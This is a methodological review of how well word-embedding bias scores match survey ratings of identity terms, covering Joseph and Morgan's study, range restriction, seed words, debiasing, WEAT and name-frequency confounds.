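The mean correlation across all conditions and all four data sets was .32, with an interval from .31 to .33. Joseph and Morgan write in their abstract that biases in embeddings "closely mirror" survey data on average, which seems too strong. A correlation of .32 means that the embedding scores account for about a tenth of the variation in the survey averages (.32 squared is about .10).

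On the other hand, the mean includes combinations that a careful researcher would avoid, such as small Twitter vectors with poor seed words. Kozlowski and colleagues earlier found a correlation of .88 between survey ratings of gender and projections in the Google News vectors. They scored words for more general concepts rather than kinds of people, which may have made the task easier or harder. Still, their result shows that a single well-chosen measurement can be far from the average of many.

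The narrow interval around .32 can also be misleading, because it describes an average over a very large number of correlations, many of which share the same survey answers. For a single measurement with 56 identity terms and a correlation of .32, the usual 95 percent interval is about .06 to .54.

### The effect of the embedding model

Depending on the embedding model, the correlation was up to .35 lower than with the FastText reference. The drop was smaller among models with 300 numbers per word, so researchers can avoid much of it, at least on average, by not using smaller models.

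Nine of the twelve models produced the highest correlation for at least one dimension. Some of these results are probably due to chance, since with about 50 terms, models with similar correlations can easily change rank. But Joseph and Morgan also report that NumberBatch was the only model with consistently high correlations for age, a difference that looks more systematic.

This weakens the case for treating the choice of model as unimportant. Someone who wants to measure beliefs about age could get a useful result from NumberBatch and a poor one from a model that works well for gender. The regression can't represent this, because it gives NumberBatch the same effect on age as on every other dimension. It would need an interaction term for each combination of model and dimension. Without these terms, the estimated average effect can be small even when the effect on one dimension is large.

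### The effect of the seed words

Joseph and Morgan describe the effect of seed words as limited, except for gender. When they measured gender with the words from their own survey slider instead of *he* and *she*, correlations fell by about .5 on average. They call the slider words "a terrible choice" for gender, but point out that using slider words caused such a problem for only one of the seventeen dimensions.

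However, ten of the seventeen dimensions could not have produced another exception, because each had only one seed list, the words from the survey. These were strength, activity, age and the institutions. The results chart includes six lists for gender, three for race and two for goodness.

For those ten dimensions, the effect of the seeds also can't be separated from the effect of the dimension. The correlations for age, for example, could be low because texts contain little information about the age people expect a *lawyer* or a *thug* to be, or because the words on the slider, "young" and "old", are poor seeds (*old* describes houses and jokes as well as people). When every measurement of age uses the same seeds, regression can't distinguish between these explanations. Counting age's lower correlations as an effect of the dimension supports the claim that "what" matters more, even if better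 seeds would have removed the difference.

*Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (2024) takes a different view of seeds. It describes their selection as ad hoc and says that the choice, number and order of word pairs, and the way a researcher combines them, strongly affect the quality of the resulting dimension. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Joseph and Morgan mostly compared lists that earlier researchers had chosen with some care. Such lists can give similar results even if less carefully chosen ones would do badly. But the slider words for gender look sensible and still failed, which suggests that careful selection is not always enough.

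### The effect of the formula

Changing the formula made little difference. Even RIPA, which Joseph and Morgan consider among the most scientifically appealing methods, brought only marginal gains. The one consistent pattern they found was that formulas using all the related groups, such as all five racial groups, did slightly better than those that compare two groups at a time.

Much of this result follows from the algebra. On a dimension with two ends, three of the seven formulas are equivalent or nearly so, so the regression had little chance of finding a difference between them. The result is more informative for RIPA and for Bolukbasi and colleagues' principal component, which can give different results from the other formulas.

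The workaround may also explain why the pair-based formulas were slightly less accurate than formulas that handle many groups. The pair-based formulas used it, with White or family as the standard of comparison, for all the race and institution dimensions, which make up twelve of the seventeen. Their lower accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how they perform on gender or goodness.

The supervised formulas that Joseph and Morgan left out need words that people have already rated. Such ratings often exist for present-day English, and *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* uses them to improve on dimensions built from seed words alone. The supervised formulas differ from the seven formulas more than the seven differ from each other, so including them could well have increased the effect of the choice of formula.

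### The effect of the dimension

The dimension had the strongest effect on the correlation with the survey. Correlations were highest on average for the institutions. They were also high for gender but not for age or race, and they were higher for goodness and strength than for activity. Joseph and Morgan attribute much of this pattern to how widely the average survey answers vary across identity terms.

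They don't state the size of the dimension effect in the text. In their plot of the seventeen effects, the scale runs from 0 (politics) to −.8, so the gap between the best and worst dimensions is probably near .8.

Part of that gap may come from the survey questions. For institutions, the question was how readily one idea brings another to mind, which is close to the kind of association word vectors record. For race, respondents had to estimate percentages, and on average they put the White share above 20 percent for every term. If the survey had asked how strongly *thug* brings Black people to mind, the correlation for race might have been higher. The comparison can't test this because each dimension had only one form of question. Changing the question would not change the topic, so this part of the gap arguably belongs under "how".

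*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) distinguishes convergent validity, which a measure has if it correlates with other credible measures of the same thing, from predictive validity, which it has if it predicts measures of related things. Joseph and Morgan treat their correlations as evidence of convergent validity. But an estimate of the percentage of thugs who are Black and an association between the words *thug* and *Black* may measure related but different things. If so, a modest correlation between them would not indicate that the embedding measurement is faulty.

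### Comparing "what" with "how"

In the reported figures, the choice of dimension can change the correlation by perhaps .8, more than any single choice of method. The seed words can change it by .5, the embedding model by .35 and the formula by very little. But a researcher makes all of these choices together, and in this regression their effects add up. Measuring gender with the slider words in the worst embedding model would give a correlation about .85 lower than using *he* and *she* in the reference model, which is about as large as the whole gap between the best and worst dimensions. Few researchers would make both mistakes, but "how" bias is measured has a small effect only if the researcher has already made reasonable choices.

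Gaps between the best and worst options are also a crude way to compare influence. They tend to grow with the number and variety of options, and Joseph and Morgan had seventeen very different dimensions but only seven formulas, most of them similar. Adding a tiny embedding model would make the choice of model look more influential, and dropping race would make the choice of dimension look less so. The gap also doesn't reflect how the options in between perform. With twelve models, it is .35 whether one model or six perform .35 worse than the rest, but the choice of model matters much more often when six do.

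A fairer comparison would calculate how much of the total variation in survey accuracy each factor explains, including interactions between factors. Joseph and Morgan's *embedding impressions* (2020), a public online repository, contains the survey answers, the code that computes the embedding scores and a script that produces the main results. Its documentation describes the files but lists no effect sizes, so anyone who wants these shares has to calculate them from its data and code.

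Joseph and Morgan state their conclusion for all four data sets, but some are better tests of it than others. Bolukbasi and colleagues' ratings cover only gender, so they can show the effects of models, seeds and formulas but not the effect of changing the dimension. Of the other two older data sets, one allows comparisons among five personality traits and the other among three kinds of feeling. Only the new survey allows comparisons among gender, race, age and institutions, and it supplies most of the evidence that the dimension matters so much. The older data are more useful for checking smaller claims, such as the claim that formulas differ little.

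Using survey accuracy as the outcome also limits what the claim covers, because it doesn't measure how large the scores are. Suppose one model gives *nurse*, *teacher* and *engineer* scores of .30, .10 and −.20 toward *she*, and another gives them .15, .05 and −.10. Both have the same correlation with any survey, but the first shows twice as much bias. The finding that the choice of model has a limited effect on survey accuracy therefore doesn't help an auditor tell which of the two models is more biased.

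### Evidence from newer models

Later research has extended the comparison to language models without repeating its full design. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses human ratings of 301 words on 28 scales, such as bad to good and bland to savory. It projects the same words' vectors onto matching directions in the embeddings of language models, including Google's open model Gemma 3, and then looks for the few underlying components that explain how the scales vary together.

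The components in the human ratings were the familiar goodness, strength and activity. Goodness also came first in the embeddings, and the scale from bad to good contributed most to it in every model. The second component resembled vibrancy rather than strength, with *plain* and *slow* at one end and *spicy* and *fiery* at the other.

Goodness appeared in every model, while strength had no clear counterpart. This fits the idea that some dimensions are easier to recover than others whichever model one uses, but the support is indirect. The words include *tornado*, *chair* and *puppies* as well as terms for people, and the components describe how the scales relate to each other. Strength could have a high survey accuracy when measured with suitable seeds even if it doesn't form its own component.

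## Why some dimensions are measured better than others

Embeddings recover a dimension better when survey respondents see larger differences between the identity terms on that dimension. For each of their seventeen dimensions, Joseph and Morgan calculated the variance of the average survey answers across the terms. This variance correlated .91 with the dimension's effect, in their regression, on how accurately embeddings matched the survey.

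In the 2019 journal version of their study, Kozlowski and colleagues compared an embedding of books from the 1950s with a 1958 survey's ratings of several hundred words. They were the first to report that the scales with lower correlations generally had less variance in their average ratings. On the scale from rounded to angular, for example, respondents put most words near the middle.

### How spread raises a correlation

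Suppose the survey averages give each term's true position t, and the embedding score is that position plus an unrelated error e. Let σ_t be the standard deviation of the true positions across the terms and σ_e the standard deviation of the errors. The covariance of t and t + e is σ_t², because the errors are unrelated to the positions. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two sets of numbers, σ_t and √(σ_t² + σ_e²), gives the correlation:

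r = σ_t / √(σ_t² + σ_e²)

With errors of 1 and a true spread of 2, the correlation is 2/√5 = .89. If the true spread is only .5, the correlation drops to .45, so the measurement looks much worse even though the scoring formula and the size of its errors are the same. Statisticians call this range restriction.

| True spread, with errors of 1 | .5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | .45 | .71 | .89 | .97 |

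Kozlowski and colleagues' results by topic come close to a natural experiment on this effect. They had respondents rate 59 words from seven topics on a 100-point scale from White to African American. For each pair of words whose ratings differed significantly, they checked whether the Google News vectors put the two words in the same order. For first names, whose average ratings had a standard deviation of 32.46 points, the vectors ordered every pair correctly. For clothing, with a standard deviation of 4.68, they ordered 51.8 percent correctly, which is about chance. The vectors, seed words and formula were the same for both topics.

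Range restriction may be only part of the explanation for clothing. The errors may also have been larger, because the seeds for race included *black* and *white*, which also describe the colors of shirts and dresses.

Survey averages have errors too, and these lower the correlation more when the averages on a dimension differ little from word to word. In Kozlowski and colleagues' survey, individual answers about the same word had a standard deviation of 21 to 23 points out of 100. If Joseph and Morgan's respondents disagreed as much, an average of 17 answers has a standard error of about 5 points. Even a perfect embedding could then reach a correlation of only about .98 on a dimension where the averages have a standard deviation of 25 points, and about .85 where they have a standard deviation of 10. Survey error therefore contributes to the differences between dimensions, but it is too small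 to explain a gap of around .8 between the best and the worst.

### What the spread does not explain

The variance of the survey averages can't explain why embedding models differ on the same dimension, because all the models are compared with the same survey answers. Kozlowski and colleagues' correlations for race were .70 with the Google News vectors, .49 with vectors from Wikipedia, .42 with those from web pages and .17 with those from Google's collection of digitized books. They suggest that technical and scientific books contain little about race, and that converting the text to lowercase left fewer usable seed pairs.

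The choice of seed words can also change the size of the errors. *Anchoring race* compares ways of building a race dimension in three embeddings and finds that dimensions built with sub-Saharan African and European names as seeds agree best with human ratings.

The formula above also assumes that a difference between two terms in people's minds produces an equally large difference in the embedding. For some dimensions, writers may express only a fraction k of it. The correlation is then

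r = kσ_t / √(k²σ_t² + σ_e²)

Spread and expression appear in this formula only as a product. A dimension with a spread of 2 that writers express at a quarter of full strength has a correlation of .45, the same as a dimension with a spread of .5 that they express fully. We therefore can't tell from a low correlation alone whether people see few differences or seldom write about the differences they see.

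Kozlowski and colleagues had this problem with social class, where their correlations were .40 to .60, compared with .78 to .90 for gender. They list four possible reasons: respondents disagree more about class, writers disagree more about it, respondents and writers view it differently, or the survey question and the seed words capture it less well. The first reason probably contributes little, because individual answers varied only slightly more for race and class than for gender (standard deviations of 23.1 and 20.8).

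Joseph and Morgan's correlation of .91 suggests either that k and the errors are similar across dimensions or that dimensions with more spread are also easier to recover for other reasons. But the usual 95 percent interval would be .76 to .97 even if the seventeen dimensions were independent, and they are not, because twelve of them come from only two questions, one about race and one about institutions. Embeddings did poorly on race and well on institutions, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between those two questions.

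The variance that predicts accuracy is the variance in the survey, not in the word vectors. Kozlowski and colleagues found that gender accounts for .57 percent of the variance across the whole vocabulary of the Google News vectors, race for .48 percent and class for .47 percent. (Even the direction with the most variance accounts for only 3.65 percent.) These shares are nearly equal, although the three dimensions differ considerably in survey accuracy.

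### The identity-labeling experiment

A large variance shows that people see differences between identity terms, but not that they use those differences to label others. Joseph and Morgan therefore ran a labeling experiment. They asked 40 questions to each of 402 participants who had not rated the terms in the main survey.

Each question named one identity, such as *mother*, and offered four others, such as *adult*, *sister*, *son* and *lady*. Participants chose which of the four a mother was most likely to be in "is a" questions, and which was most likely to be seen with a mother in "seen with" questions. They could also answer that all four were equally unlikely, which they did 40.3 percent of the time. Joseph and Morgan excluded those answers and analyzed the other 9,597.

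For each of the 57 identities, they randomly divided the other 56 into 14 sets of four and wrote one question of each type for every set. They repeated this ten times, which produced 15,960 questions. A software fault made some pairs of identities come up more often than others.

For the analysis, they split each question into four pairs, one for each possible answer. If a participant chose *lady* for *mother*, that pair counted as 1 and the other three as 0. A logistic regression then estimated how the probability p of choosing an answer depends on how far apart the two identities are:

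log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁D₁ + b₂D₂ + … + b₁₇D₁₇

Each D is the absolute difference between the two identities' average survey scores on one dimension, after scaling all dimensions to the same spread. A negative coefficient b means participants tended to pair identities that are close together on that dimension, and a positive one means they tended to pair identities that are far apart.

Joseph and Morgan fitted the model separately for the two types of question. In "is a" questions, goodness had a strong negative coefficient, because participants rarely thought that one person would have both a good identity and a bad one. In "seen with" questions, strength had a positive coefficient, because participants expected to see powerful people with less powerful ones, such as a doctor with a patient.

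They measured a dimension's importance for labeling by the larger of its two coefficients. This measure correlated .86 with the variance of the survey averages. They concluded that embeddings are most likely to match surveys on the beliefs people rely on when labeling others.

That conclusion links importance to accuracy through the variance. Variance correlates at .91 with accuracy and at .86 with importance, so the correlation between accuracy and importance must be positive and fairly strong, but it could be anywhere from .57 to .99.

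Range restriction may also have affected the measure of importance. Scaling every dimension to the same spread magnifies the survey errors on dimensions where the averages barely differ. Errors in a predictor usually shrink its coefficient toward zero, so a dimension with little variance would look less important even if people relied on it as much as on the others.

The choice of identities could have the same effect. The list includes many terms related to institutions, such as *doctor*, *surgeon* and *nurse*, which guarantees large differences on the institutional dimensions and gives participants many natural pairs to choose. The experiment therefore shows which dimensions matter for labeling people with these 57 terms, and another list could produce a different order.

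Joseph and Morgan hope that a dimension's importance for labeling people can help researchers who have no survey judge whether that dimension is measurable. But their estimate of importance requires survey scores and living participants. A historian studying the 1920s would need other evidence that a dimension guided how people labeled one another.

### Gender, race and age

Social psychologists regard both gender and race as characteristics by which people categorize others almost automatically, but Joseph and Morgan found that embeddings recovered only gender well. Importance in social life is therefore not enough to make a dimension measurable. They point to the variance to explain the difference.

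The list of terms raises the correlation for gender, because six of the 50 terms with gender scores are family words such as *mother* and *son*. Suppose the other 44 terms have a standard deviation of .10 around the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, and the six family words lie at the two ends. Including the family words then doubles the standard deviation to .20. If the embedding's errors have a standard deviation of .10, the correlation rises from .71 to .89.

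On race, no such words widened the spread, because terms like *Asian* and *Hispanic* had no race scores. The term with the highest estimated share of Black people was *criminal*, at 47.3 percent, so the averages for that group covered less than half of the slider. Kozlowski and colleagues' word list had a much wider range on race, because it included first names they chose as typical of Black or White Americans. That probably helped them reach .70 with the Google News vectors.

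Age fits the explanation less well. The list includes *toddler*, *child*, *teenager* and *boy*, as well as *judge* and *senator*, so the terms differ widely in age. But the slider had twelve evenly spaced labels, from "Baby" to "≥100", and its upper part was of little use for these terms. The distance from the twenties to the fifties takes up only 27 percent of the slider.

In Joseph and Morgan's published data, each question's scale is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the age slider had ended at the sixties, the same beliefs about age would have had about two and a half times the variance. Their correlation with an embedding would have stayed the same, because rescaling doesn't change a correlation. A low variance on this scale is therefore partly due to the slider's end points and can't by itself make age hard to recover.

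NumberBatch recovered age with consistently high correlations. All the models were compared with the same survey answers, so at least part of the other models' poor results for age must come from their vectors or from how the seeds work in them. For race, by contrast, a narrow range of beliefs is a plausible main cause.

### Results from language models

Two later studies use a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as kind to cruel, with about 24 ratings per word on each scale. The words and most of the scales come from the 1958 survey that Kozlowski and colleagues used.

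*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* uses the table of vectors that a language model looks up before it processes a text. The table has one fixed vector for each word or word fragment, so it resembles a static embedding. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) gave two Llama models four prompts about each word, such as a request to define it, and averaged the numbers in one of the models' internal layers. Both studies defined each dimension with ten pairs of opposites.

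| | *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* | Kozlowski and Boutyline |
|---|---|---|
| Words and scales | 301 words, 28 scales | 360 words, 32 scales |
| Vectors | Input vectors of Gemma 3 | Internal layers of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B |
| Correlation with ratings, by scale | .3 to .7 | From above .3 to above .8 |
| Variance of the scores in the first three components | 40 to 55 percent | More than 70 percent |
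| The same share if all scales were unrelated | 11 percent | 9 percent |

The dimension still matters a great deal in these newer models, since the correlations for the best and worst scales differ by .4 or more. The correlations were slightly higher in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 70-billion-parameter one, so a larger model did not remove the differences. The higher top correlation in the 2026 study may come from using the internal layers, but the models, words and scales also changed.

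Neither study relates its correlations to the variance of the ratings, so neither directly tests Joseph and Morgan's explanation. The words they use also make high correlations more likely, because the researchers who designed the 1958 survey chose words that had varied widely in earlier psychological tests. A list of only occupations would probably have a narrower range on many of the scales.

### When dimensions overlap

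Three components account for a large share of the variance, which means that many of the scales overlap. When people call something kind, they also tend to call it good and beautiful. If the 32 scales were unrelated, each component would account for about 3 percent of the variance. Kozlowski and Boutyline also analyzed the scales' directions without projecting any words onto them. The first three components still accounted for more than 45 percent of the variance in the smaller model and more than 33 percent in the larger one.

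The directions for different scales overlap in much the same way as people's ratings on those scales. In the Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, many pairs of directions have cosines between .1 and .3, and these cosines correlate at .76 with the correlations between the same scales in the survey. The overlap therefore seems to be meaningful, and in the 2025 study, removing it by whitening made the scores agree less with people's ratings.

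But overlap between dimensions makes good survey accuracy harder to interpret. Suppose strength and goodness ratings correlate .60 in a survey, and a researcher's "strength" score actually measures only goodness, without error. The score would still correlate .60 with the survey's strength ratings, and the researcher might conclude that the embedding captures beliefs about strength.

One way to check is a partial correlation, which estimates how far two measures still agree after removing what each shares with a third. For an embedding score e, a survey scale s that it should measure and an overlapping survey scale g, the formula is

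r(e, s | g) = [r(e, s) − r(e, g) r(s, g)] / √{[1 − r(e, g)²] [1 − r(s, g)²]}

If the strength score correlates .50 with rated strength and .70 with rated goodness, and the two ratings correlate .60, the score's correlation with rated strength falls to (.50 − .42)/.57 = .14 after controlling for rated goodness. Almost all of the score's apparent accuracy for strength could then come from goodness.

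The same difficulty affects race. Joseph and Morgan's respondents associated thugs with badness, power and the justice system, and estimated that many thugs are Black. If an embedding places *thug* toward the Black end of a race dimension, that may be because the word is associated with race, or because the embedding's words for Black people lie closer to words for bad things in general. Both would be worrying, but they are different biases, and a correlation with one survey scale isn't enough to distinguish them.

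Experiments that change the vectors show that the overlap also affects what language models write. Kozlowski and Boutyline shifted a word's internal representation along one scale and asked the model to rate the word on another. Shifting *piano* toward "beautiful", for example, makes the model more likely to call it soft. This side effect was larger when the directions of the two scales were closer. In the 2025 study, side effects in the smallest Gemma model averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. They were much weaker in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one, but so was the intended effect.

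## How the choice of identity terms changes the result

The same word vectors can look free of gender bias with one list of identity terms and biased with another. Joseph and Morgan tested vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had altered to remove gender stereotypes, by correlating each term's position on the gender direction with people's beliefs about its gender. The correlation was .05 (p = .84) for the occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used, so the alteration seemed to have worked, but it was .4 (p < .05) for the terms in Joseph and Morgan's own survey.

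The p-value for the occupations is probably a misprint. If the test used all 287 occupations, a correlation of .05 gives a p-value of about .40. The t statistic is about .84, so Joseph and Morgan may have printed that instead of the p-value. Neither value is close to significant, so the contrast between the lists remains.

### What debiasing leaves in place

Bolukbasi and colleagues call their method hard debiasing. It finds the gender direction g, a vector of length 1, and removes it from every word that ought to be neutral:

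new w = [w − (w · g) g] / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

The subtraction leaves a vector at right angles to g, and the division restores its length to 1. *Nurse* then scores 0 on the gender direction. A further step adjusts pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that every neutral word is equally close to both words in a pair.

The method keeps the gender of words that are gendered by definition, so that software can still connect *queen* with women. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked out 218 such words using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 words in the full vocabulary of three million. The 218 words include *mother*, *father*, *sister*, *brother*, *daughter* and *son*, all of which have gender scores in Joseph and Morgan's survey. They also include a few jobs, such as *maid*, *ballerina* and *handyman*.

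This could explain the two correlations. On a list of neutralized occupations, every score is 0 apart from rounding errors, which should not correlate with anything. Adding six family words restores some variation. In the earlier example, 44 terms are near the middle of the survey scale and six family words are at its two ends. If the 44 terms all score 0 in the embedding and the family words score 1 or −1, the correlation is .88, even though none of the 44 terms has a gender association left.

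Joseph and Morgan don't say whether their correlation of .4 includes the family words. It is well below .88, so the example can't exactly describe what happened. Recalculating the correlation without the six family words would show how much they contribute, and Joseph and Morgan have published the survey answers needed to do this.

*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that *aunt* and *uncle* are associated with a gender by definition, but *nurse* should not be. If the .4 correlation comes from *mother* and *son*, the debiasing did what its designers intended. If the correlation persists without those words, the vectors still contain stereotypes that the test on occupations missed.

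Joseph and Morgan reasonably object that researchers evaluate debiasing almost entirely on gender and occupations. A good result on those tests is weak evidence that debiasing works for other identity terms, and weaker evidence that it works for age or race.

### A ranking test for single beliefs

A correlation for a whole list doesn't show which terms the embedding places well, so Joseph and Morgan also calculated an accuracy for each term on each dimension. For *boy* on the age dimension, they took the terms that respondents clearly considered younger or older than a boy and counted how many the embedding put on the correct side of *boy*. They considered a difference clear if the ranges of one standard error around the two averages did not overlap.

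In an invented example, *boy* averages .12 on the age slider, *toddler* .05, *kid* .11, *teenager* .18 and *judge* .55, each with a standard error of .01. *Kid* is too close to *boy* to count. If the embedding correctly places *toddler* below *boy* and *judge* above *boy*, but wrongly places *teenager* below *boy*, the accuracy for *boy* is two out of three.

Guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was 74.9 percent in the new survey, 82.1 percent for Bolukbasi and colleagues' gender ratings, 72.0 percent for Smith-Lovin and Robinson's ratings of goodness, strength and activity, and 71.4 percent for Agarwal and colleagues' personality ratings.

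These are best-case figures because, for each dimension, Joseph and Morgan used the combination of embedding model, seed words and formula that had correlated most strongly with the same survey. A researcher without a survey can't choose the combination this way.

The selection also helps to explain why 74.9 percent sounds better than the average correlation of .32. If two sets of scores follow bell curves and correlate at r, the share of pairs that they put in the same order is

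½ + arcsin(r) / π

By this formula, 75 percent corresponds to a correlation of .71. The real correlations behind the ranking results were probably somewhat lower, because leaving out close pairs makes the ranking test easier.

### Extreme terms and middling ones

Accuracy was almost perfect for terms at the extremes of a dimension but varied widely for terms near the middle. Joseph and Morgan tried to predict accuracy from four properties of each term: its distance from the median term in the survey, how much respondents disagreed about it, how common the word is, and how many senses it has in WordNet. Together these explained 17 to 34 percent of the variation in accuracy, depending on the data set, and only distance from the median was a consistent predictor.

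Part of this pattern would appear even if the vectors were equally accurate for all terms, because an extreme term is far away from most other terms and so is easier to place on the correct side of them. Suppose the true positions follow a bell curve and the embedding adds random errors of the same typical size to all terms, giving an overall correlation of .71. A term two standard deviations from the middle will be on the correct side of about 88 percent of the other terms, compared with about 70 percent for a term exactly in the middle.

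Joseph and Morgan suggest that it may be safest to study only the most extreme embedding results. That seems sensible, but their test shows high accuracy for terms that are extreme *in the survey*. A historian has only the embedding scores, which can be extreme because of an error.

Distance from the median also doesn't explain some failures. On the dimension for how Black people expect a group to be, the embedding ranked *thug* and *criminal* correctly against every term in the comparison. It didn't do this for *liberal*, although *liberal* is similar to them on the other three properties too. Joseph and Morgan don't know why. The failure is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because all the comparisons for *liberal* use the same vector, and one wrong score can make dozens of them wrong.

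### Could another list put race ahead of gender?

Embeddings recovered gender well and race poorly with Joseph and Morgan's terms. Joseph and Morgan suggest that a list of heavily racialized terms without strong gender associations "might well reverse" this result. No one appears to have tested this.

According to the earlier formula for range restriction, embeddings would do better on race than on gender if the listed terms differed much more on race and the errors were equally large for both. But the errors may be larger for race, for example because its seed words are more ambiguous, and embeddings could then still do better on gender. Testing such a list would help show whether embeddings do poorly on race because the usual terms differ too little on it or because the vectors and seed words for race are worse.

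The nearest evidence comes from Kozlowski and colleagues, whose list varied widely on race because it included first names. The correlation in the Google News vectors was still lower for race (.70) than for gender (.88). However, first names differ by gender as well as race, so this wasn't the kind of list the conjecture is about.

Such a list may be hard to put together. *Unequal Representations* (2020) found that both GloVe and the contextual model BERT represent Black identity as implicitly masculine and female identity as implicitly White. Many racialized terms probably have a gender association too. *Thug*, for example, probably makes people think of a man.

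Studies that look only at occupations, the most common choice in this field, could easily underestimate how much racial bias an embedding contains. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) reports that racial bias shows up less clearly in occupations than gender bias does, and more clearly in associations with positive and negative words. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some racial pattern in occupations. On a direction from *minorities* to *whites*, *parliamentarian*, *deputy* and *lawyer* were near the *whites* end, and *butler*, *footballer* and *socialite* were near the *minorities* end.

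Anyone could run a rough version of the test on Joseph and Morgan's public data by choosing the terms that differ most on race and least on gender. Only 51 of the terms have race scores, so the result would be imprecise. With 20 terms, for example, a correlation of .50 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about .07 to .77.

### Short lists and differences between words

WEAT and similar tests often use few words. One set of lists for religious bias has 15 words, such as *rabbi*, *church* and *quran*, for three religions, and 11 words for stereotypes. The list for the stereotype of Christians contains only *judgemental*, *conservative* and *familial*.

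Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) argue in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* that tests such as WEAT make researchers too confident. WEAT averages each word's cosine similarities before it compares the groups, so the comparison leaves out how much the individual similarities vary.

To illustrate this, they simulated two groups of eight words whose cosines with the seed words were random noise. They report that about 38 percent of 10,000 simulations gave an effect size at least as extreme as the 1.27 in one of their examples. That percentage seems far too high, because if the scores of 16 words are pure noise, fewer than 1 percent of simulations should give an effect size beyond 1.27 in either direction. The permutation test's p-value for their example, roughly .002 or less, is consistent with this lower figure.

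So the simulation is not good evidence that noise often produces large effects, but Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak are still right that the averages leave out information. The permutation test regroups the target words but keeps the seed words fixed, so a low p-value doesn't show that the result would hold with different seed words, such as another list of pleasant words.

Their alternative is a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each quantity and narrows it using the data. It uses every cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) separately, and sorts the words being compared with *muslim*, for example, into four kinds: stereotypes of Muslims, stereotypes of other religions, neutral descriptions of people, and unrelated words such as *hamburger*. For a group word p and a kind of comparison word k, the model is

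distance ~ Normal(μₚₖ, σ), with μₚₖ ~ Normal(Mₖ, τₖ)

Here μₚₖ is the average distance between one group word and one kind of comparison word, and Mₖ is the average for that kind across all the group words. The standard deviation σ measures how much individual distances vary, and τₖ measures how much the averages for single group words vary. Because these single-word averages come from a shared distribution, the model pulls an estimate based on little data toward the overall average.

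Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak applied the model to Google News, GloVe and Reddit vectors. The intervals were wide, and most differences were small. For religion, words were not systematically closer to the stereotypes of their own group than to those of other groups. For gender, words such as *he* and *she* were about equally close to male and female stereotypes. In the Reddit vectors, for example, the distances were about .6 for both kinds of stereotype and about .9 for neutral words.

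The gender result seems to contradict the strong associations that other researchers found, but the model may not be well suited to detecting them. Unlike the association score, it doesn't subtract the closeness that a word like *nurse* has to both *he* and *she*. It also has no term for the individual stereotype word, so differences between words in this shared closeness remain as noise and widen the intervals.

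The results for single words are easier to accept. *Muslim* was closest to stereotypes of Muslims, but *priest* was closest to neutral descriptions of people and otherwise showed no clear pattern, so one average for "religious bias" describes neither word well.

Looking at single words also changes how successful debiasing appears. When another research team debiased the Reddit vectors for religion, the average distance between religious words and all the stereotypes rose from .859 to .934, where 1 means unrelated. Although this average suggests an improvement, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found that *muslim* remained as closely tied to its own stereotype, relative to the others, as before. For *christian* and *jew*, debiasing reversed whether their own or other groups' stereotypes were closer.

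### Names as stand-ins for groups

Many studies use personal names to represent racial groups because the obvious words are ambiguous. *The Pile* (2021), which documents a large collection of text for training language models, analyzes phrases such as "black man" because *black* and *white* alone often don't refer to race. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* uses names to find directions for groups that lack good pairs of opposites, and reports as a check that words like *latino* and *hispanic* lie close to one such direction.

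The names that researchers think of limit which biases they can find. Swinger and colleagues give the example of an expert in the United States who doesn't think to test for caste discrimination and so misses a bias against certain Indian surnames. Where the names come from also matters. *Anchoring race* found that race dimensions built from American names generalized less well than those built from sub-Saharan African and European names.

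A bigger problem is that names differ in how common they are. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) show how this difference can look like prejudice. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and trained a shared word2vec model on a sample from all of them. For each area, they then continued training it on 500,000 local tweets. They used WEAT to score each area for anti-Black bias, with much the same names and pleasant and unpleasant words as Caliskan and colleagues.

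They compared these scores with five other measures of racial attitudes or segregation. The table shows the standardized coefficients, which are ordinary correlations when there are no controls. The standard controls include poverty, education and population.

| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Share of Black residents | Frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | .23 | .22 | .12 | .06 |
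| Explicit bias | .23 | .14 | .16 | .10 |
| Racial resentment | −.19 | −.10 | −.09 | −.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −.23 | −.18 | −.12 | −.08 |
| Residential segregation | −.19 | −.12 | −.12 | −.12 |

All five correlations were significant without controls and with the standard controls, but none was significant after controlling for how often Black names appeared in the tweets relative to White names. Van Loon and colleagues conclude that WEAT was only measuring how rare the Black names were.

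Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and that embeddings tend to place rare words near other rare words. A rare name therefore ends up closer to unpleasant words, whatever is written about the people who have it. Black names are rarer on Twitter in areas where fewer Black people live, so those areas appear more prejudiced.

The negative correlations support this explanation. Areas with more racial resentment had *less* anti-Black bias according to WEAT, which would be strange if WEAT were measuring prejudice. The control for name frequency is less conclusive, because the frequency of Black names is closely related to the share of Black residents, which could affect people's attitudes as well as the vectors. For segregation, the coefficient was −.12 with each of the three sets of controls, so name frequency explained no more of it than the other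 controls did. A more direct test would be to delete random tweets containing White names until both groups of names were equally common, then retrain the vectors and check whether the bias score changed.

The frequency of other words matters too. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics* (2022) found that estimates of gender, ethnicity and affluence bias can depend heavily on how common the words are, and that this effect differs between sets of embeddings.

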